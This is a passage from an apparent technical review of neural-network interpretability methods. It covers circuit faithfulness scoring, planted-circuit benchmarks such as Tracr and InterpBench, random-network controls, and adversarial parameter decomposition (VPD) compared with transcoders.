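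However, the losses in the resampling condition are small. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three different replacements, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a 1-point difference is three answers out of 300. Some circuits that count as worse may not be worse on a larger sample. The two scores can also disagree without any distortion, because a tiny change in probabilities can alter the top answer when a larger one does not.

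Geng and colleagues found larger losses when they made circuits by swapping some connections in published circuits for others. On Greater-Than, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4 per cent with resampled activations to 53.4 per cent with zeros. With zeros, the favoured circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 points. But when the researchers compared the published indirect-object circuit with edited versions, 33.9 per cent of pairs were misranked with means and only 3.9 per cent with zeros.

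These comparisons are limited because the behaviour score also relies on resampling. It measures how well a circuit performs when activations from other prompts replace everything outside it, not how the circuit works inside the intact network. This gives a faithfulness score that uses resampling an advantage over one that uses zeros. The 53.4 per cent figure therefore shows that zeros and resampling often rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is right. This objection doesn't apply to the misrankings under resampling, because both scores there use the same kind of replacement.

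### Restoring the usual inputs

To test whether distortion causes the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs in which the faithfulness score favoured the worse circuit on both sets of prompts and that circuit was worse by at least 0.5 points. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the intact network's activations on some of the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, using one set of prompts to find selections that reversed the ranking and the other to confirm the reversal.

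They reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of their groups of connections was enough. The restored connections were typically the outside inputs to a single component, as with *v* in the example.

This is good evidence that the replaced inputs affect which circuit scores higher, but weaker evidence that distortion made the original rankings wrong. With up to 50 attempts per pair, the search might reverse some rankings whenever two circuits have similar scores, so it would help to know how often it overturns a correct ranking. The restored activations may also supply part of the answer, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. If the activations do, the circuit is missing a necessary part and its low faithfulness score was fair.

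Researchers can avoid replacing parts of the model by using a circuit's description to predict how the intact model will behave. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small finds the recipient by ruling out the repeated name, so repeating both names should confuse it. They added a sentence that mentioned the recipient again, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day." The model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated the other name instead, it did so 0.4 per cent of the time. These results support the general algorithm, but not the role of each head. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

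### Circuits in vision transformers

Researchers can swap one name for another in a sentence and leave everything else alone, but it is harder to remove an object from a photograph without making the image look unnatural. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) solves this with inpainting. Software finds the object's outline, cuts the object out and fills the gap with plausible background, so that a photograph of a zebra on grass becomes a photograph of grass.

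Their method, Vi-CD, looks for the connections that a vision transformer uses to recognise one class. It starts with every connection between the model's attention and MLP blocks, replaces the activation on each with the one from the inpainted picture, and discards the connection if this barely changes the logit of the correct class relative to the others. The researchers used 128 pictures per class, all of which the full model had classified correctly.

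Researchers measured the faithfulness of the circuits Vi-CD found as the percentage of pictures of the relevant class that each circuit alone still classified correctly. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, Vi-CD's circuits were nearly perfectly accurate with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing connections at random. Vi-CD also did far better than both methods on OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

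The comparison with random pruning shows that the choice of connections matters. However, every test picture for a zebra circuit contains a zebra, so a circuit that always answered "zebra" would score 100 per cent for accuracy. A better test would include pictures of other animals. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this problem by combining the circuits for two classes, and report that the combined circuit could tell the classes apart without further training.

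Inpainting also limits what the circuit can explain. The two pictures have the same background, so replacing a connection that carries only background information changes nothing, and Vi-CD discards it. The researchers consider this an advantage because it focuses the search on the object. But if the full model recognises zebras partly from the grass, the circuit will omit this, just as patching with a teddy bear hid the role of fur in the cat score. Circuits for the same class also differed somewhat between runs.

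Żukowska and colleagues then used circuits to defend OpenCLIP against typographic attacks, in which written words in a picture mislead the model. They found circuits that carry the effect of the words and subtracted the typical change that the words cause in those circuits' activations. The success rate of attacks using large words fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so the result depends on which components are changed. The experiment is weaker evidence about how the components are connected, because it changes their activations without testing each connection.

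### Checking the steps inside a circuit

A circuit can match the network's final output and still have the wrong intermediate steps. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds a measure of those steps. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on each layer of a vision transformer and builds circuits from the learned features. For each picture, it selects the features in the last layer that most affect the score of the correct class, then the features in the layer before that most affect those, and so on back to the first layer.

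The study uses three measures:

- *Faithfulness* is (circuit − empty) ÷ (full − empty), where each term is the score of the correct class with the circuit, with no features or with all of them. If the scores are 9, 2 and 10, faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.875.
- *Completeness* applies the same formula to the network that remains after the circuit's removal. Lower is better, so the study reports 1 minus this value. This resembles only one case of the criterion that Wang and colleagues used, in which K is the whole circuit.
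- *Causality* measures how much the circuit's later features weaken when researchers remove its features in an earlier layer. If one later feature falls from 4 to 1 and another from 2 to 1, the reductions are 75 and 50 per cent, and the average is 62.5 per cent.

The researchers calculated these for 1,500 ImageNet pictures and averaged over circuits of different sizes. The table gives the range across three models: a standard vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP.

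| Measure | Random circuits | Selected circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 27–30% | 82–94% |
| 1 − completeness | 78–90% | 99.6–99.8% |
| Causality | 31–36% | 54–55% |

Random circuits scored 78 to 90 per cent on completeness, probably because removing enough features of any kind ruins the prediction, so a result of 99.6 per cent is less conclusive than it seems. Faithfulness separates the selected circuits from the random ones far more clearly. It may still hide some errors, because the researchers capped values at 100 per cent, so a circuit that exaggerated the model's response counted as a perfect match.

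The causality result is evidence that the selected features influence one another more than random features do. But the measure removes all of the circuit's features in a layer together and averages the effect on later features, so a circuit could score well even if some of the connections drawn between individual features were wrong.

The researchers also tested whether removing misleading features would reduce specific errors. In a circuit for the class "freight car", one feature responded to graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. If the model relies on this feature, removing it should make the model less likely to mistake graffiti alone for a freight car. Across seven classes with similar problems, removing the misleading feature made the model better at distinguishing real examples from pictures with only the misleading cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where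 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

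## Testing discovery methods where the answer is known

In most of the experiments so far, nobody knew what parts the network had. Laboratory scientists deal with a similar problem by running an instrument on samples whose contents they know. A positive control contains the substance the instrument should detect, and a negative control does not. Interpretability researchers similarly test whether a method finds the parts planted in a network, and whether it reports parts in a network that has none.

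### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) explains how the compiler behind the two hard-coded circuits turns a program into weights. One program in the paper computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to and including each position. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the fractions are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5.

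Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each node can take.
3. Turn each node into a component. An operation on single tokens becomes an MLP block, and an operation that combines tokens becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the components to layers, so that each one runs after those it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the running total that all the layers share.
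6. Write out the weights.

The compiled network for this program has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions encode the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions. One MLP block computes the marks and one attention head averages them, while the other two layers do nothing. A sound discovery method should return that block and head.

Compiled networks are easy to check, but unlike trained networks, they have mostly zero weights and activations and no features in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compressed version. The network above worked just as well when compressed from 14 dimensions to 6. A compressed network that sorted numbers was also nearly perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single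 number, whereas the compiled network used a separate dimension for each position. The researchers could therefore no longer assume that the program described the network exactly. They recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method, not as full validation.

### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, took a different route to realistic weights. They matched each step of a program to a component of a new network, then trained the network to meet three goals:

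- On ordinary inputs, it gives the right answer.
- If the researchers replace a matched component's activation with the one from another input, the output changes just as the program's output would.
- If they replace an unmatched component's activation, the output stays the same.

Suppose the program again computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "aax", it outputs 0, 0 and 0.33. The marks for "xxa" are 1, 1 and 0, and if the program uses them while processing "aax", it outputs 1, 1 and 0.67. The network must also output 1, 1 and 0.67 for "aax" when the researchers copy in the matched MLP block's activations from "xxa". When they instead copy in an unmatched head's activations, the network must still output 0, 0 and 0.33. An earlier version of this training lacked the third goal, and components outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

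The collection contains 86 networks, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Their weights look much more like those of normally trained networks than compiled weights do. For the fraction program, the KL divergence between the network's weight distribution and that of a normally trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled version.

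However, components outside the planted circuit can still affect a network's output. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 networks by replacing these components with their average activations. Replacing one at a time had almost no effect, but replacing all of them together left accuracy on the 14 classification tasks between 63 and 100 per cent. The network for the fraction program did worst, with no answers within 0.05 of the correct value. Replacing so many activations can push any network into an unusual state, which may explain part of the drop. Training had also replaced only one component outside the circuit at a time, so it did not directly prevent several of them from contributing together. A method that returns an extra component in these 16 networks may therefore occasionally be right. For 69 newer networks, the researchers replaced random sets of components outside the circuit during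 training.

### Scoring a recovered circuit

When researchers know the true circuit, they can count a method's mistakes. Suppose 10 of a network's 100 connections belong to the circuit, and a method returns 12 connections, including 8 of those 10. The method has wrongly included 4 connections and missed 2.

- *Recall* is the share of the true connections that the method found, which is 8/10, or 0.8.
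- *Precision* is the share of the returned connections that are true, which is 8/12, or 0.67.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of the other connections that the method wrongly returned, which is 4/90, or about 0.04.

Most methods return larger or smaller circuits depending on a threshold, so Gupta and colleagues plotted recall against the false-positive rate at many thresholds and measured the area under the curve. An area of 1 means the method ranks every true connection above every false one, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

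This score can hide poor precision when the circuit is a small part of the network. If the network in the example had 1,000 connections, with the same 10 in the circuit, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 8 correct connections and 44 wrong ones. The point on the curve would stay the same, but precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.15, and most of the connections found would mislead someone trying to understand the circuit.

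On the 16 networks, a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen score from the gradient-based EAP about 91 per cent of the time, and one from a learned mask over components 74 per cent of the time. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and the mask. Hand-found circuits are a poor standard for judging these methods. In GPT-2 small, for example, some components outside the published indirect-object circuit affect the output more than some inside it.

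### Why success may not carry over to trained networks

A planted network is small and performs one task, so a method only has to separate the circuit from components that do almost nothing. In a language model, the other components support thousands of other behaviours, and some also contribute a little to the behaviour under study.

Geng and colleagues ran the same discovery methods on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in ordinary language models. On every InterpBench task, the circuits that EAP-IG found gave the same answer as the full network at least 99.7 per cent of the time on average. In the language models, agreement was 83.0 per cent for completing acronyms and 34.5 per cent for the Docstring task. The lower agreement may be due to the small size of the circuits rather than to the method. Each circuit had to be the same size as the published one, and the published circuits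 did little or no better.

Choosing between circuits was also harder in the language models. With resampled activations, the behaviourally worse of two discovered circuits got the better faithfulness score in 18.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 8.7 per cent in InterpBench. This shows that an error rate measured on planted circuits can be too optimistic, but the tasks and networks differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

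A method can also do worse on planted circuits than it would elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks met the second and third goals perfectly. The small gradients could explain why EAP did badly. The researchers call the benchmark a worst-case test, and argue that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. But if EAP failed because this training made the gradients small, its failure is weak evidence of how it would do on networks with larger gradients.

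### Recovering modules from a Boolean function

Tracr and InterpBench test methods for finding circuits, while *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) tested the search for modules using Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Each function was represented as a graph of simple operations such as AND and OR. Some graphs contained parts that use separate inputs, and others contained a part whose result several later operations reuse. One graph had neither, so the correct answer was a single module.

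Consider a function with four inputs and four outputs:

- *y*₁ = *x*₁ AND *x*₂
- *y*₂ = *x*₁ OR *x*₂
- *y*₃ = *x*₃ AND *x*₄
- *y*₄ = *x*₃ OR *x*₄

The function graph has two unconnected halves. A network could learn the function without being divided the same way, and ordinary training often did not produce the division. For a function of this shape, Patil and colleagues compared the strength of paths between related inputs and outputs with that of paths between unrelated ones. In networks with two or three hidden layers, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of path apart by strength.

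They therefore pruned the networks, first removing hidden units and then connections. They retrained the network after each round and stopped when it could no longer match its original accuracy. In the example, two hidden units are enough. Unit *h*₁ adds *x*₁ and *x*₂. Output *y*₁ is 1 if the sum is above 1.5, and *y*₂ is 1 if it is above 0.5. Unit *h*₂ does the same for the other half. Ideally, pruning leaves these two units and 8 of the 16 connections between layers.

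The next step is to group the units in each layer by the later units they can reach.

| Input | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | *y*₃ | *y*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The distance between two inputs is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their rows. It is 0 within each pair and 1 across pairs. The method scores a grouping with the formula for modularity (*Q*), but uses distances instead of similarities, so a lower score (*M*) is better.

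With the groups {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₃, *x*₄}, no distance lies inside a group and each group accounts for half of the total, so *M* is 0 − (0.25 + 0.25), or −0.5. Splitting one of the pairs gives −0.375, which is worse. This score can't be trusted to recognise two extreme cases, in which all the units belong together or every unit belongs alone. The separability test deals with those. It compares the number of later units that two rows share with the number expected by chance:

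expected overlap = (units reached by the first × units reached by the second) ÷ number of later units

Each input reaches 3 of the 6 later units, so two inputs would share 3 × 3/6 = 1.5 of them on average by chance. The two groups share none, so they should not be merged. Inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ share all 3, so they should stay together. The test also separates *h*₁ from *h*₂, which share none of the four outputs when chance would give 1.

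Finally, the method joins two groups in neighbouring layers if at least 90 per cent of the connections leaving the first go to the second, and at least 90 per cent of those entering the second come from the first. Here both figures are 100 per cent. The method then joins the outputs in a similar way and recovers the modules {*x*₁, *x*₂, *h*₁, *y*₁, *y*₂} and {*x*₃, *x*₄, *h*₂, *y*₃, *y*₄}, which match the two halves of the function.

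In one set of trials, Patil and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step. They recovered parts with separate inputs in every setting where the networks learned the function. For a reused part, the recovery rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across settings, with only four networks in each. They also trained networks to classify two handwritten digits placed side by side, and recovered two separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. In a harder digit task with several levels, the method usually found the output modules but often merged the middle layers into one.

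The Boolean results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tuned it on the same four functions they used to validate it. But some of the failures may not be errors, since several graphs can represent the same Boolean function, and many unsuccessful trials recovered a valid alternative with a few more connections. In these experiments the researchers knew the structure of the task but had to assume that the network shared it, whereas Tracr fixes the structure of the network itself. Pruning also changes the network, so recovering modules afterwards doesn't show that the original network had them.

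### Networks with nothing to find

As a negative control, researchers usually take a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, so a method for finding learned mechanisms should find none in it. Méloux and colleagues call it a "dead salmon" when a full analysis of such a network still produces an explanation.

In one simple example, researchers randomised the weights of a copy of BERT, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for signs of whether each sentence was positive or negative. Many directions in the network's activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove most or all of these. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

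Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also seem to explain untrained networks, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports. Good automatic descriptions of an SAE's features are therefore not enough to show that the network learned those features. Researchers would also have to show that features from a random network score lower.

### What a random network still contains

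A layer with random weights can still preserve information about its input. Suppose two untrained units receive random weights, so that the first outputs 2 × fur + wheels and the second outputs fur + 3 × wheels. A probe can recover fur exactly by multiplying the first output by 3, subtracting the second and dividing by 5. This shows that the layer carries information about fur, but not that the network has learned to detect it.

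Language has even more structure to recover. If a random network gives every word its own arbitrary activation pattern, a probe can still learn that the pattern for "terrible" tends to occur in negative reviews. Similarly, an SAE could find a feature for a particular word, and a description of that feature could be perfectly accurate. In both cases, the method would be recovering real structure that comes from the text.

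Méloux and colleagues compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised copies. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies. The layers that did not beat the copies may still contain the information, but probes found about as much of it in networks that had learned nothing.

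A third test probed Pythia-160M for the locations of places. The researchers kept the model's trained embeddings, which are the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, and randomised only the later blocks. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. This figure fell to about 38 per cent after the random blocks but rose slightly after the trained ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers. Most of the location information that a probe finds in the final layer was therefore already in the embeddings, though the trained blocks added some.

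### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate made from limited data. Researchers would state in advance what questions the explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how they will measure its errors. They would then report how uncertain the result is, list any other explanations that fit equally well, and test the result against specific alternatives.

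The basic test applies the whole method to several randomised networks and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If a probe scores 80 per cent on the trained network, and 3 of 100 random networks reach 80 per cent, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 0.05 threshold only if none of them scores as high as the trained one.

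Besides randomising all the weights, researchers can randomise a single block to see what that block adds, shuffle the labels to see whether the method would fit anything, or use a partly trained copy to see when a structure appears. Some of these controls take no more than one extra run of the network. Others take much more compute, because a method that trains an SAE would need a new one for every random network.

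One objection is that better methods will solve these problems without a statistical framework. Méloux and colleagues reply that many improvements so far, such as limiting the complexity of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This reply is fair, and the advice to report controls and uncertainty is hard to fault. The rest of the framework is less decisive because researchers can still choose questions and a measure of error that favour their explanation, although readers would at least see the choice.

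Beating a random network is also a weak test, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. A trained network can beat its shuffled copies without having parts that perform recognisable sub-tasks, as the networks that memorised random labels did. The comparison can also be hard to set up for circuits, because a random network cannot finish the sentence about Mary and John, which leaves no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce.

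Planted networks provide a negative control that avoids this last problem. An InterpBench network performs its task and contains unmatched components that a sound method should leave out. These components would be a better control if removing them together had no effect, which the newer training is meant to achieve.

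## Decomposing the weights and ablating them adversarially

In most of the experiments so far, researchers found a set of parts and then tested it. In parameter decomposition, they test the parts as they search for them. They split a network's weights into many pieces and train the pieces until, for any input, the network works as before when the pieces not needed for that input are removed. In the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), an optimiser also looks for the removals that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD in April 2026 to decompose a small language model.

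### What the components must do

The approach has four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing the rest, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is simple.

Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, explains in episode 41 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025) that without the last requirement, a single component equal to the whole network would be a trivial solution. It would add up exactly to the network's weights, and no input would need more than one component.

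In the earlier pair of units, with weights of 3 on the straight connections and 1 on the crossing ones, the number of components needed depends on the input. For the input (1, 1), the second component contributes nothing, so ablating any amount of it leaves the output unchanged. For (3, 1), the components give (8, 8) and (2, −2), which add up to the output (10, 6), so both are needed.

### Why removal must work in any combination

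Suppose that on some input, component A adds 3 to a score and component B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes everything outside a circuit at once would count both as unneeded. But removing only one changes the score by 3, so both are in use, and the third requirement means both must count as important.

The same requirement excludes invented components. Suppose a network adds 3 to a score whenever a picture contains fur. A decomposition could include three copies of this mechanism, labelled "cat fur", "dog fur" and "rabbit fur", which each add 3 for any furry picture, and a fourth piece that subtracts 6 so that the pieces still add up to the original weights. For a picture of a cat, the "cat fur" piece alone gives the right score of 3. But if any combination of the other three, supposedly unneeded pieces can be removed, the score can range from −3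 to 9.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every training input has its own component, built to give the right output for that input alone. This decomposition would reproduce the network perfectly on the training data, but it would be a lookup table that anyone could build without examining the network's internals.

Adversarial ablation could also let researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an account of a whole behaviour. If one set of components explains the network's output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together must still work for both inputs, because the extra components make no difference. Researchers can't safely combine circuits that they have tested only in isolation.

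### Earlier versions and their toy networks

The first version was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in which each component was as large as the network. According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on each input. It keeps the most influential components, trains them to reproduce the network's output, and penalises those with high rank. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its output. Each component in the two-unit example has rank one.

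APD needed a great deal of memory, since a thousand components took up as much space as a thousand networks. Researchers also had to fix in advance how many components to keep. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) changed both things. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and learns how important each one is on each input. A rank-one subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction, so for a matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs it takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. (A rival method by Chrisman and colleagues, L3D, looks for directions in the weights that rebuild the gradients of individual examples, not the weights themselves.)

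Researchers first tried these methods on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network, like those Elhage and colleagues trained, compresses five features into two units and then expands them again. SPD finds five subcomponents in each of its two weight matrices, one for each feature, although each matrix has a rank of only two. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* explains that this works because each subcomponent in the first matrix reads a single input, so when only one feature is present, the other four subcomponents read zero.

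In the second matrix the directions overlap, and the unneeded subcomponents give nonzero readings. In the earlier example with fur, wheels and leaves, a picture with only fur gives negative readings for wheels and leaves. The network sets these readings to 0 anyway, so removing the wheel and leaf subcomponents does not change its output.

In another test, this network had an extra matrix in the middle, which passed both units on unchanged. SPD split the matrix into two subcomponents, both of which were active on every input. Researchers would therefore group them into one component, which is correct for a matrix that does the same thing to every feature. Bushnaq and colleagues also cite a study in which SPD identified induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated phrase, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task.

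These are useful positive controls, but like the compiled networks, they are a minimum requirement. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried to scale SPD to language models, they found faults that the toy networks had not exposed.

### The VPD algorithm

VPD keeps most of SPD and changes how it chooses what to remove:

1. Split each weight matrix into a set of rank-one subcomponents, which may outnumber its rank. Whatever they fail to account for goes into a leftover piece, so the total always equals the original weights.
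2. Train a second network to give each subcomponent a *causal importance*, *g*, at every position in the text. A value of 1 means the subcomponent must stay, and 0 means it should be removable.
3. Turn each importance into a mask, *m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*, where *r* is between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1. If *g* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, the mask is 0.6.
4. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, run the network and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones. Do this once with random values of *r* and once with values that gradient ascent has chosen to make the divergence as large as possible.
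5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce a loss with five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions under the most harmful masks found | Removal in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed predictions under random masks | Removal in any combination |
| Importance minimality | High importance values | Few subcomponents per input |
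| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter at many positions | Simplicity |
| Leftover penalty | The squared size of the leftover piece | Adding up to the weights |

The minimality term adds up *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents and positions. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, because the term is easier to optimise when *p* is high, but a low *p* favours one high importance over several middling ones. When *p* is 0.4, two importances of 0.5 add about 1.5 to the term, while an importance of 1 and another of 0 add only 1.

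The frequency term is needed because one rank-one subcomponent can take part in two unrelated computations. Some appeared to do this, with one computation when the value they read was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. When importances are 0 or 1, the term gives each subcomponent a penalty of n × log₂(n + 1), where n is the number of positions at which it matters. A subcomponent that matters at 8 positions has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4. Two subcomponents that matter at 4 positions each have a total penalty of 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or 18.6, so training favours splitting the computations between them.

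Random masks alone would miss many errors. Suppose VPD wrongly gave an importance of 0 to components A and B, whose effects are +3 and −3. Random masks would change the score by 1 point on average, and the worst masks would change it by 3. With 100 such pairs, random masks would typically change the score by only about 12, because their effects would mostly cancel, while the worst masks would change it by 300. Bushnaq and colleagues found that if they trained without the adversarial term, an adversary could make the predictions worse than random guesses.

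VPD also avoids the choice between mean, resampled and zero activations, which had a large effect on circuit scores. It still removes a subcomponent's whole contribution, including any constant part, so a subcomponent that only sets a typical level of activation counts as important almost everywhere. The importance network is a bigger complication, because nobody has interpreted it and, going by its dimensions, it has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. Researchers can still check its importance estimates by running the masked model.

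### Results on a language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 remained "alive", meaning their average importance was above one in a million. A typical position in the text used about 205 of them, or 2.1 per cent.

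The table shows how well the model predicted text with different masks and without the leftover pieces. A lower loss is better. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the intact model needed to reach the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
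| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance under VPD raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about a fifth on (geometric) average. This rise is small, but late training also reduces the loss only slightly, so the model is back to where it was after 11.8 per cent of its training. The only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues found is 10 per cent, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the models are so different.

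Random masks keep about half of each subcomponent marked as unneeded, and they do less harm than removing those subcomponents entirely. These subcomponents must therefore still help a little.

Adversarial masks do far more harm, and the harm depends on how long the optimiser searches.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
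| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the model gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary, the divergence would be at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search makes the model much worse than that without removing any subcomponent that VPD marked as fully important. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is not robust to a search of this length. It meets the third requirement only for random removals and short searches.

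### Six subcomponents or 150

The adversarial test matters most when researchers use the subcomponents to build circuits. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction by removing as many as they could while keeping "her" likely, as many circuit methods do. They then repeated the search with random and adversarial masks on everything outside the circuit.

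| Probability of "her" | Circuit of 6 | Circuit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks on everything else | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks on everything else | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The circuit of six subcomponents is easy to read. Four carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. These parts correspond closely to the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit. The smaller circuit also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". However, it leaves out the subcomponents that suppress other predictions, so it explains how the model could arrive at "her" but not why the model doesn't predict something else. It would still look like a success by the usual standard of faithfulness.

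Both circuits make "her" more likely than the full model does, partly because the search rewarded a high probability for the right word rather than a match with the full model's probability of 0.586. A fairer search would penalise circuits for exceeding that probability.

In a second example, the usual test would have missed a step that the model needs, and showing this does not require an adversary's choice of masks. When a short formula contains an open angle bracket, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one layer's relevant attention subcomponents from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so the model clearly relies on them. In the usual test, which removes everything outside a circuit of 158 subcomponents, deleting the same subcomponents leaves the probability at almost exactly 1. With adversarial masks on everything outside the circuit instead, it falls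 to 0.021.

Bushnaq and colleagues say these results cast some doubt on the subnetworks most other methods find. The doubt is reasonable for learned masks, because training a mask can create a function as well as discover one. It is unclear how far the doubt extends to circuits of whole attention heads, because the researchers did not test any published circuit with adversarial ablations. Wang and colleagues used an early version of the same idea when they searched for the sets of heads that produced the largest gaps, and they too found failures that random removals had missed.

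### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative for dividing up a model's MLP blocks is a transcoder, a second model that learns to imitate a block using a small number of active features. A per-layer transcoder imitates one block, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder can help imitate several.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured how much the loss rose. For any given number of active parts, the loss rose less with VPD than with either kind of transcoder, under three ways of counting the parts. But the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because it was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to rebuild the activations in each layer.

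The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions. They also varied the inputs to each replacement block, using either the original model's activations ("clean" inputs) or activations that already contain the errors of earlier replacements. In a third condition, they replaced only one block at a time. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD, where lower is better.

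| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with earlier errors |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained one block at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 in all three conditions | – |

VPD no longer leads overall, because the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they trained for. Its advantage is that it does about equally well in all three conditions. If a replacement computed exactly what the original block computes, the source of its inputs would hardly matter. The transcoders' large losses suggest that they learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves prediction but doesn't reflect what the original model does. Some of VPD's stability may come from its training, which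 also exposes it to many mixtures of intact and damaged matrices.

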